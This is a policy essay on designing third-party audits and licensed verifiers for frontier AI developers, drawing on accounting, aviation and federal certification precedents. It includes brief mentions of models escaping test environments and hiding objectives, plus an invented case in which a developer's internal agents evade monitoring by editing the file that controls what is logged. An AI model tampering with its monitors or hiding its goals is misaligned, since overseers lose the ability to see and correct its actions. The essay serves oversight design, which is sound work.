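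Kramer also noticed that the four reports had dates spread over nine weeks, with EY's last, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove some findings. The board's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. He admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

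His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The Big Four's rate was also only 12 per cent in 2020, before it rose to 26 per cent in 2022. Swings this large may reflect changes in the inspectors' strictness as well as in the auditors' work. The inspectors had not become lenient with everyone, since they still found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they checked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But that figure does not resolve Kramer's worry, which is about the largest firms.

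Academic research gives better evidence that inspections help. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments barred it from doing so. Before inspections began, there was no observable difference between the two groups. Afterwards, Lamoreaux found better audits among those open to inspection, even in countries that had their own audit regulator. The governments did not choose at random whether to admit inspectors, but the similar starting points make other explanations less likely.

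DeFond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after critical inspections, auditors gave unfavourable opinions on their clients' internal controls more often. These opinions were generally justified. The improvement in audits came with higher audit fees.

Customers did much less to discipline auditors. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman examined 483 inspection reports and found that bad reports did not reduce an audit firm's market share, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. If AI developers behave the same way, publishing reports on their auditors will not be enough to drive out careless auditors.

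Auditors may also work harder only when they expect a check. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined audit firms' inspections of their own staff. These inspections are often predictable, and teams put extra effort into the audits that inspectors later select. After a good rating, teams returned to their earlier level of effort. An overseer of AI auditors should therefore inspect some audits at random and without warning.

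### The board in 2026

The board survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it in 2025, but the SEC then replaced all but one of its members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9 per cent to $362.1 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), and expected its staff to shrink from 864 to 817 over the year, according to Thomson Reuters. Enforcement had already slowed. Cornerstone Research (2026) counted 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the board's chair left in July and five afterwards.

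The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and review individual audits mainly to check how that system works in practice. In a June speech, he argued that inspectors can't learn enough about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample of audits. This criticism is fair, and he promised that reviews of individual audits would continue. But a firm can do poor audits even if its system looks impressive on paper, so the change will weaken oversight if there are too few reviews to detect such firms. The SEC approved changes to the quality-control standard on 2 November, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

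An agency that supervised AI auditors could lose staff and independence in the same way after a change of government. Fees fixed by law would protect its income better than yearly budgets would, but a president could still appoint lenient leaders.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, while a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

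The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing initially presented the MCAS flight-control software as a small addition that would operate only in rare conditions. It later made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

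A 2019 review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The reviewers thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed engaged. A 2020 congressional investigation found that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also faced pressure from the company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

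The FAA was also slow to act on a clear warning. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

In 2019, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing a safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it returned part of that job in September 2025. An AI regulator could likewise take back one task, such as biological testing, from a verifier and leave the rest of its licence in place.

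### McAllister's eight programmes

In *Harnessing Private Regulation*, McAllister (2014) studied eight federal verification programmes in which agencies supervise private checkers. The programmes were run by six agencies and covered products such as imported food, medical devices, toys and electrical equipment. She read the rules and reports, and interviewed 20 officials and other experts.

Self-reported qualifications proved unreliable in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trial with six firms that certified farmed shrimp. The firms reported that they met most of the FDA's requirements, but FDA staff who visited their headquarters found that most firms did not fully meet the majority of them. Each visit took at least four people three to five days.

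The FDA next watched the firms' auditors at work. It judged 28 audits on 11 skills whose absence could lead an auditor to miss unsafe food. Only three of the 11 skills appeared in most of the audits. Auditors in just four audits showed that they understood how to identify and control the hazards. Some auditors applied another country's standards, although the FDA had told them which ones to use.

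Agencies also struggled to find enough staff. In 2007, the office in charge of the organic food label had nine employees and a budget of $1.5 million. Of its 44 foreign certifiers, five never had the required on-site review, and 24 had their review more than two years after receiving conditional approval.

Training private inspectors was slow as well. Four years after the FDA set up a programme for medical device factories, only eight of its 16 inspection organisations had completed their training. Manufacturers seldom used the programme, partly because they feared it would make the FDA look at them more closely.

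Withdrawing approval took even longer. The federal workplace safety agency told one testing laboratory in 2007 that it no longer appeared independent, because its new owner also held a large stake in a manufacturer of electrical products. The agency made a preliminary decision against the laboratory in 2011 but had not made a final one by 2013. In the programme's history, only two laboratories had lost their approval for poor work.

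McAllister recommends that agencies decide in advance how many audits they will check, require the auditors' clients to agree to unannounced visits, and keep the power to punish regulated companies directly. She also describes a food safety law that makes laboratories send certain results straight to the government, which gives the laboratories less reason to please their clients. Stricter programmes cost more, and she would reserve the strictest rules for the most serious risks. Frontier AI poses risks of that kind.

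### Would a careless verifier lose its licence?

Fathom, a non-profit that Andrew Freedman co-founded and runs, is the main promoter of licensed verifiers for AI. It believes verifiers will work carefully because the government can revoke their licences. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for allowing revocation "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". A verifier that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once, which should deter careless work more than a fine would.

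Keller Scholl, replying to Freedman, argues that the penalties would come too late, as they did for the credit rating agencies. They may also be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left.

Michael (2006), in *Self-Regulation for Safety and Security*, saw a similar difficulty in protecting the public from terrorism, where there is no good measure of success but failure is "tragically obvious".

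To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a careless verifier's clients have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a careful verifier's clients. The careless verifier still has a 95 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰) of going ten years without a catastrophe among its clients. If the government waits for one before acting, it will almost never catch the verifier in time.

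Scholl is therefore right about schemes that rely on catastrophes to reveal bad work. The FRONTIER Act does not strictly require a catastrophe before the government revokes a licence, but somebody would have to notice earlier that a verifier's conclusions were wrong. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent, and overseers need similarly early warning of bad work by verifiers.

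One such signal is a near miss, for example when a model escapes its test environment without doing serious damage. The overseer could check whether the verifier's last report had examined that environment and warned about it. Currently, though, many near misses may go unreported. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. Reporting therefore has to be compulsory. The overseer should also not simply count incidents, because a developer with good monitoring will find more of them.

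Repeat audits can check a verifier's work even when nothing has gone wrong. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the verifier's tests, as in Gujarat. If the second team easily broke Tarn's filters after the verifier had reported that they were strong, the verifier would have to explain the difference. Like paying auditors for accuracy, this works better for repeatable tests than for judgments about overall risk.

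An overseer could also test the verifier by planting faults. With Tarn's help, it might weaken a filter on a test copy of the model without telling the verifier, or add records of a staged escape attempt to the logs, and see whether the verifier noticed. Anthropic researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

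Suppose a careful verifier finds 90 per cent of planted faults and a careless one finds 40 per cent. If the overseer plants ten faults a year and suspends any verifier that finds fewer than seven, a careless verifier has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a careful one has about a 1 per cent chance of failing. This method is far quicker than waiting for a catastrophe, but it tests only for faults that the overseer can imagine and reproduce. Verifiers might also learn to recognise planted faults, so the overseer would have to keep inventing new ones.

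### Are there enough auditors?

Freedman and Hadfield think talent is not the obstacle, because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, the leading cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. But a Fathom author writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Both can be true, because capable people exist but lack reliable methods for measuring some of the most important risks. Licensing auditors would not give them those methods.

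The expertise is also scattered. The specialist evaluators are small. The Big Four accounting firms each have hundreds of thousands of employees, but few who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. A licensed verifier would probably have to combine several kinds of organisation.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people the work requires. Answering one main question about one developer took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 11 weeks, or 28 person-weeks. A verifier that had to answer four such questions twice a year would need about five full-time people per developer, or 60 for a dozen developers. This estimate is low because a verifier would also have to test models and inspect security. Even so, finding enough people looks possible if developers do not hire them first.

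Licensing could still create a bottleneck. If the government licensed only three verifiers and each had four clients, withdrawing one licence would leave a third of the industry without a verifier. Those developers would also have to stop releasing models if each release needed a verifier's approval. To avoid this, the government might tolerate bad work, which is Scholl's point about large accounting firms. It could reduce this danger by licensing verifiers for particular risks, barring a weak verifier from taking new clients before removing it, and paying others to keep spare capacity. Lowering the entry requirements would produce more verifiers, but the shrimp trial is a reason not to lower them.

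The supervising agency would need people who can repeat attacks on filters, examine a model's internals, inspect a data centre's security and tell whether an auditor asked the right questions. If repeating a fifth of the work takes a fifth of the staff, a dozen such people could check the work of the 60 in the estimate above. The agency would need others to plant faults, investigate incidents and handle appeals. It would recruit from the few organisations it oversees, so it would need rules to keep former employees out of decisions about their old employers, and enough other staff to make those decisions.

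## What would a complete specification have to say?

An audit scheme can fail because of one badly drafted clause. A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change much about what employers did, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group.

A complete proposal for frontier developers has to fill in sixteen clauses:

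1. Covered firms: which developers must take part?
2. Covered activities: do the rules apply to training and internal use, or only to released models?
3. Standard: what does the auditor measure the developer against?
4. Auditor: what skills and independence must the auditor have?
5. Appointment: who picks the auditor, and who can dismiss it?
6. Payment: where does the money come from, and can the fee depend on the result?
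7. Access: which models, records and staff may the auditor examine?
8. Timing: how often does an audit take place, and how soon after a major change?
9. Form of opinion: what may the auditor conclude, and how must it express doubt?
10. Publication: what does the public get to read, and who may redact it?
11. Report to government: who must tell officials about a failure, and how quickly?
12. Consequences: what must the developer do after a failure, and who can stop a model?
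13. Liability: what is a good or bad result worth in court?
14. Oversight: who checks the auditor's work?
15. Appeal: who can challenge a finding, and does the penalty wait for the decision?
16. Revision: who updates the rules, and when do they expire?

Payment, access and reporting are easy to postpone because they cause the most argument. After the White House accord, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that all three were still unsettled. The Council on Foreign Relations found similar gaps in plans for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. The plans did not settle who would finance the body, whether developers could refuse it access, or how to classify findings too sensitive to publish.

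### Four schemes, clause by clause

The table uses the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026. For the supervised SRO, it uses the version in Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which is more detailed than his April proposal.

| Clause | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | Six signatories | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Any firm maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, plus others the supervisor designates |
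| Covered activities | Training and use of models | The framework and required reports, including on internal use | Frameworks, safeguards and internal use | The whole life of a model, including internal use |
| Standard | "Robust" controls; blank on what that means | The developer's own framework | Annual audit: the framework, subject to federal minimums. IVO: "acceptable" mitigation; blank on how much risk that allows | SRO rules; blank on their content |
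| Auditor | An outside auditor or evaluator; blank on qualifications | A competent third party with no financial interest | A similar third party, plus a licensed IVO for the largest firms | The SRO's enforcement staff |
| Appointment | The company | The developer | The developer | The SRO |
| Payment | The company; blank on fee terms | The developer; no fee that depends on the result | The developer | A levy on providers of computing power; blank on the rate |
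| Access | Blank | Documents; blank on interviews and models | Records, systems and staff | Blank |
| Timing | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; blank on how often it reports | Every year from 2028; blank on a finishing date | Every year; IVO reports at least every six months | Before deployment; blank on later intervals |
| Form of opinion | Blank | Departures from the rules, state of internal controls, methods and conflicts | IVO findings and corrections, then an opinion on the developer's response | Pass or fail on safety tests; blank on other findings |
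| Publication | Blank | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report | Blank |
| Report to government | Blank | Redacted report from the developer | Full IVO report at once; 72 hours for an imminent catastrophe | Blank |
| Consequences | The company must deal with problems; blank on penalties | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines and emergency orders; blank on when corrections are compulsory | Extra tests or monitoring from the SRO; suspension or large fines from the supervisor |
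| Liability | Blank | Blank on what an audit is worth in court | Most claims over catastrophes barred against IVOs, but not against developers | Blank on lawsuits over harm |
| Oversight | Blank | Blank | The Under Secretary can revoke an IVO's licence; blank for annual auditors | The supervisor can examine and punish the SRO |
| Appeal | Blank | Through the courts | Hearing and court review of emergency orders; blank on IVO opinions | SRO board, supervisor, then federal court |
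| Revision | Companies meet to develop standards; blank on dates | The state may accept equivalent federal rules | The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them | The supervisor updates the threshold and can demand new rules |

The accord leaves seven clauses completely blank and six partly blank. Some blanks in the other schemes are reasonable. Congress would be unwise to write a biology test into a statute, for example. The FRONTIER Act leaves such details to an official who must issue regulations, but the accord gives no official that duty.

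Thomas covers money and enforcement in detail but says little about access, publication, reports to government or lawsuits over harm. Cloud companies and other providers of computing power would pay the levy and pass it on to their customers, so the SRO's budget would not depend on any one developer. The supervisor would approve the budget, and the statute would set a minimum and maximum levy. Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each.

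The proposals also differ on who can stop a dangerous model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. Under one, known as GAAIA, attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a model's deployment after an outside assessor found an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role.

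### Do they meet the 1994 conditions?

ACUS wrote its conditions for private bodies that exercise delegated public power. Of the four schemes, only the supervised SRO clearly fits that description, but the conditions still reveal weaknesses in the other three.

The accord meets few of these criteria. Its standard is vague, it doesn't cover non-signatories, and no statute gives an agency power to enforce or amend its rules. The threat of direct regulation, one of the motives ACUS listed, also looks weak. CNBC reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let them regulate themselves.

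Illinois has a statute and an attorney general who can sue. But the state cannot rewrite a developer's framework, so the standard is only as clear and demanding as the developer makes it. The Act also fails the condition that government effectively review the private body's work, because auditors need no licence that officials could withdraw for careless work, and officials may see only a redacted report.

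The FRONTIER Act gives government much stronger powers over the largest developers and their IVOs. It fails the condition on clear standards because it leaves the meaning of "acceptable" largely to each IVO. Its appeal rights are also incomplete. A developer could contest an emergency order, but the bill sets out no similar hearing for disputing an IVO's opinion.

The supervised SRO comes closest to meeting the conditions. Membership would be compulsory for domestic developers above the threshold, and the supervisor could write its own rule if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline. Disputes would normally go through a settlement process first, which fits ACUS's advice to use informal and consensual procedures where appropriate. The proposal fails the condition on public access to records because Thomas doesn't provide for any such access. The rules have not been written,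 so nobody can yet judge whether the proposal meets the condition on clear standards.

It is less certain that the SRO's board would be unbiased. Thomas now wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and developers to elect the industry governors instead of each holding a seat. This fills a gap in his April proposal. But after the first board, each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas hopes this will produce governors whom both sides respect, though it would also let developers reject anyone they expected to be tough.

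Thomas relies on the board because the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, which makes any supervisor subject to political control. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas would also let the supervisor edit rules only on the SRO's assigned subjects, a narrower power than ACUS wanted. This limit protects a good board from a political supervisor, but it could also protect a board that the industry has captured.

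The SRO's appeal clause has a recent precedent. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, reports that FINRA changed its expulsion rules after the 2024 *Alpine* ruling and that a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. The piece also suggests that any compulsory AI scheme of this kind expire after five years unless it has improved security without becoming a cartel, but Thomas includes no such expiry date.

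### Other attempts at a specification

The most detailed conditions for evaluators come from an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people had signed when the Forum published the letter on 18 September, and Jefferson Public Radio later put the number above 200. The signatories want every frontier developer to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

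- Independence: frontier developers may not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings.
- Variety: each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Openness: evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. Redactions must be time-limited and protect only specified interests, such as security and trade secrets.
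- Protection: developers may not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering findings, and its funding should be secure even if it makes them.
- Access: evaluators see what the developer's own senior risk assessors can see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

These terms would fill in most of the clauses on auditors, payment, access and publication, but they leave open how much risk is acceptable and what a developer must do after a bad finding. A developer could therefore give an evaluator everything the letter asks for and still ignore the resulting report.

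Even the independence condition needs more detail. The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's 19-page standard for outside evaluations, as an example of the terms it calls for. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that AEF-1's checklist covers whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

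Bak-Coleman's clearest example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". That answer was literally correct, so the question is too narrow to reveal the job talks.

Another gap concerns auditors' ties to competitors of the developer they assess. Goodfire, which is to assess OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but the standard bans financial control only by the developer under assessment. Under the stricter rules for American cardiology guidelines, an expert with ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. The open letter is also stricter than AEF-1 because it rules out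 ownership or control by any frontier developer, though a small shareholding might not count as either.

CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals, and its companion piece sets out eight factors that CDT considers necessary for outside assessment to work. CDT worries that assessments will miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. According to Jefferson Public Radio, CDT wants assessors to cover subjects from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity, and to examine incentives inside the company as well as the technology. This scope is far wider than Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk. It would include a chatbot that flatters its users, but it would require a larger team and leave that team less time for biological weapons.

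CDT and California legislators also disagree about legal requirements. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told the station that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both may be right, since a legal duty may make a company that already wants to find its problems more guarded, while a careless company may do nothing without one.

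*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with Scott Singer as lead writer, starts from California's frontier safety law, SB 53. Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and his co-authors justify the approach by the uncertainty about AI. Acting too early could entrench bad rules, but waiting could leave people exposed, so they argue that the law should first produce better evidence.

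The Carnegie report focuses on which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California still needs stronger evaluation, sufficient reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

Others think the evidence already justifies stricter rules. In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, attributes the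 recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than existential danger. A containment rule would also address engineering failures, so his explanation is not a reason to reject that part of the letter.

California's governor has asked a group of experts to consider two of the missing clauses. The group was due to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at developers of the most powerful systems, and whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring embedded evaluators would go well beyond the state's current laws on auditors.

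The open letter, CDT and Carnegie all call for outsiders to check developers' claims, but they differ on who should do the checking and how much it should cover. They also have people in common, so their agreement is not fully independent. Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to NPR. He signed the Forum's open letter and helped write the Carnegie report. Miranda Bogen signed the letter and is an author of both CDT pieces.

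### An example with every clause filled in

The following specification for Tarn is an illustration and not a recommendation. "The agency" is an invented regulator.

| Clause | Specification |
|---|---|
| Covered firms | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and spent $1 billion on AI in three years |
| Covered activities | Training, internal use and release |
| Standard | Monitoring software must catch at least 95 of 100 staged attempts by an internal agent to reach a forbidden server |
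| Auditor | A licensed firm whose staff have not worked for, advised or discussed a job with any frontier developer in the past two years |
| Appointment | The agency draws a qualified firm at random for a three-year term |
| Payment | $4 million a year from a fund that all covered developers must pay into |
| Access | Everything Tarn's own risk staff can see, plus private interviews |
| Timing | A test every quarter and a full audit every year |
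| Form of opinion | Pass, fail or unable to conclude, with the scores and main doubts |
| Publication | A summary within 30 days of the notice of a finding |
| Report to government | Within 72 hours of a failed test |
| Consequences | From the day after the notice, agents may work only while an employee watches, until the software passes a retest; $200,000 for each day Tarn disobeys |
| Liability | Either side may use the audit as evidence in court |
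| Oversight | The agency repeats a random fifth of the tests |
| Appeal | Within ten days, to a panel that decides within 20; the restriction stays in force |
| Revision | The agency reviews the standard every year; the scheme expires after five years unless the legislature renews it |

On 6 March 2028, the auditor runs the quarterly test, and Tarn's software catches 82 of the 100 attempts. The auditor repeats the test the next day to rule out a mistake and gets 80. On 8 March, it notifies Tarn's board and the agency. From 9 March, Tarn's agents may work only while a person monitors them, which stops most overnight jobs.

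In a private interview, an engineer explains the failure, whose cause is not clear from the scores. The agents can edit a file that controls what the monitoring software records.

Tarn appeals on 13 March, arguing that a firewall would have stopped eight of the 18 attempts the software missed in the first test. On 24 March, the panel accepts this but upholds the failure, because the corrected score of 90 is still below 95. Bad luck is a poor explanation for that score, since software that really catches 95 per cent of attempts would score 90 or lower only about 3 per cent of the time. A score of 94 would have been harder to interpret, because the same software would score below 95 in about 38 per cent of tests. A careful drafter would therefore require a longer test for scores near 95.

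By 22 March, Tarn has moved the file to a computer that the agents cannot reach. The software catches 98 attempts in a retest on 29 March, and the agency lifts the restriction the next day. The auditor publishes its summary on 7 April. It takes 23 days to get from discovery to a successful retest, but the agents work without adequate supervision for only the first three.

If the specification did not cover internal use, the auditor would have no right to test the internal agents in March. It would first test the monitoring software 182 days later, on 4 September, when Tarn prepared to sell agents that relied on it. If each day of poorly supervised work carries a 0.5 per cent chance that an agent breaks into another company's computers, the chance of at least one break-in over those 182 days is 1 − 0.995¹⁸², or about 60 per cent. Over the three days in the original version, it is about 1.5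 per cent.

Suppose instead that internal use is covered, but an appeal puts the restriction on hold. Tarn appeals as soon as it gets the notice on 8 March, and its agents keep working without adequate supervision until the repair on 22 March. That makes 16 days in total, and a chance of about 8 per cent. Tarn might also take longer over the repair, since it would no longer lose overnight work while the panel deliberated. But if the auditor had made a mistake, this version would have spared Tarn the weeks of disruption that the original would have caused before the panel corrected it.
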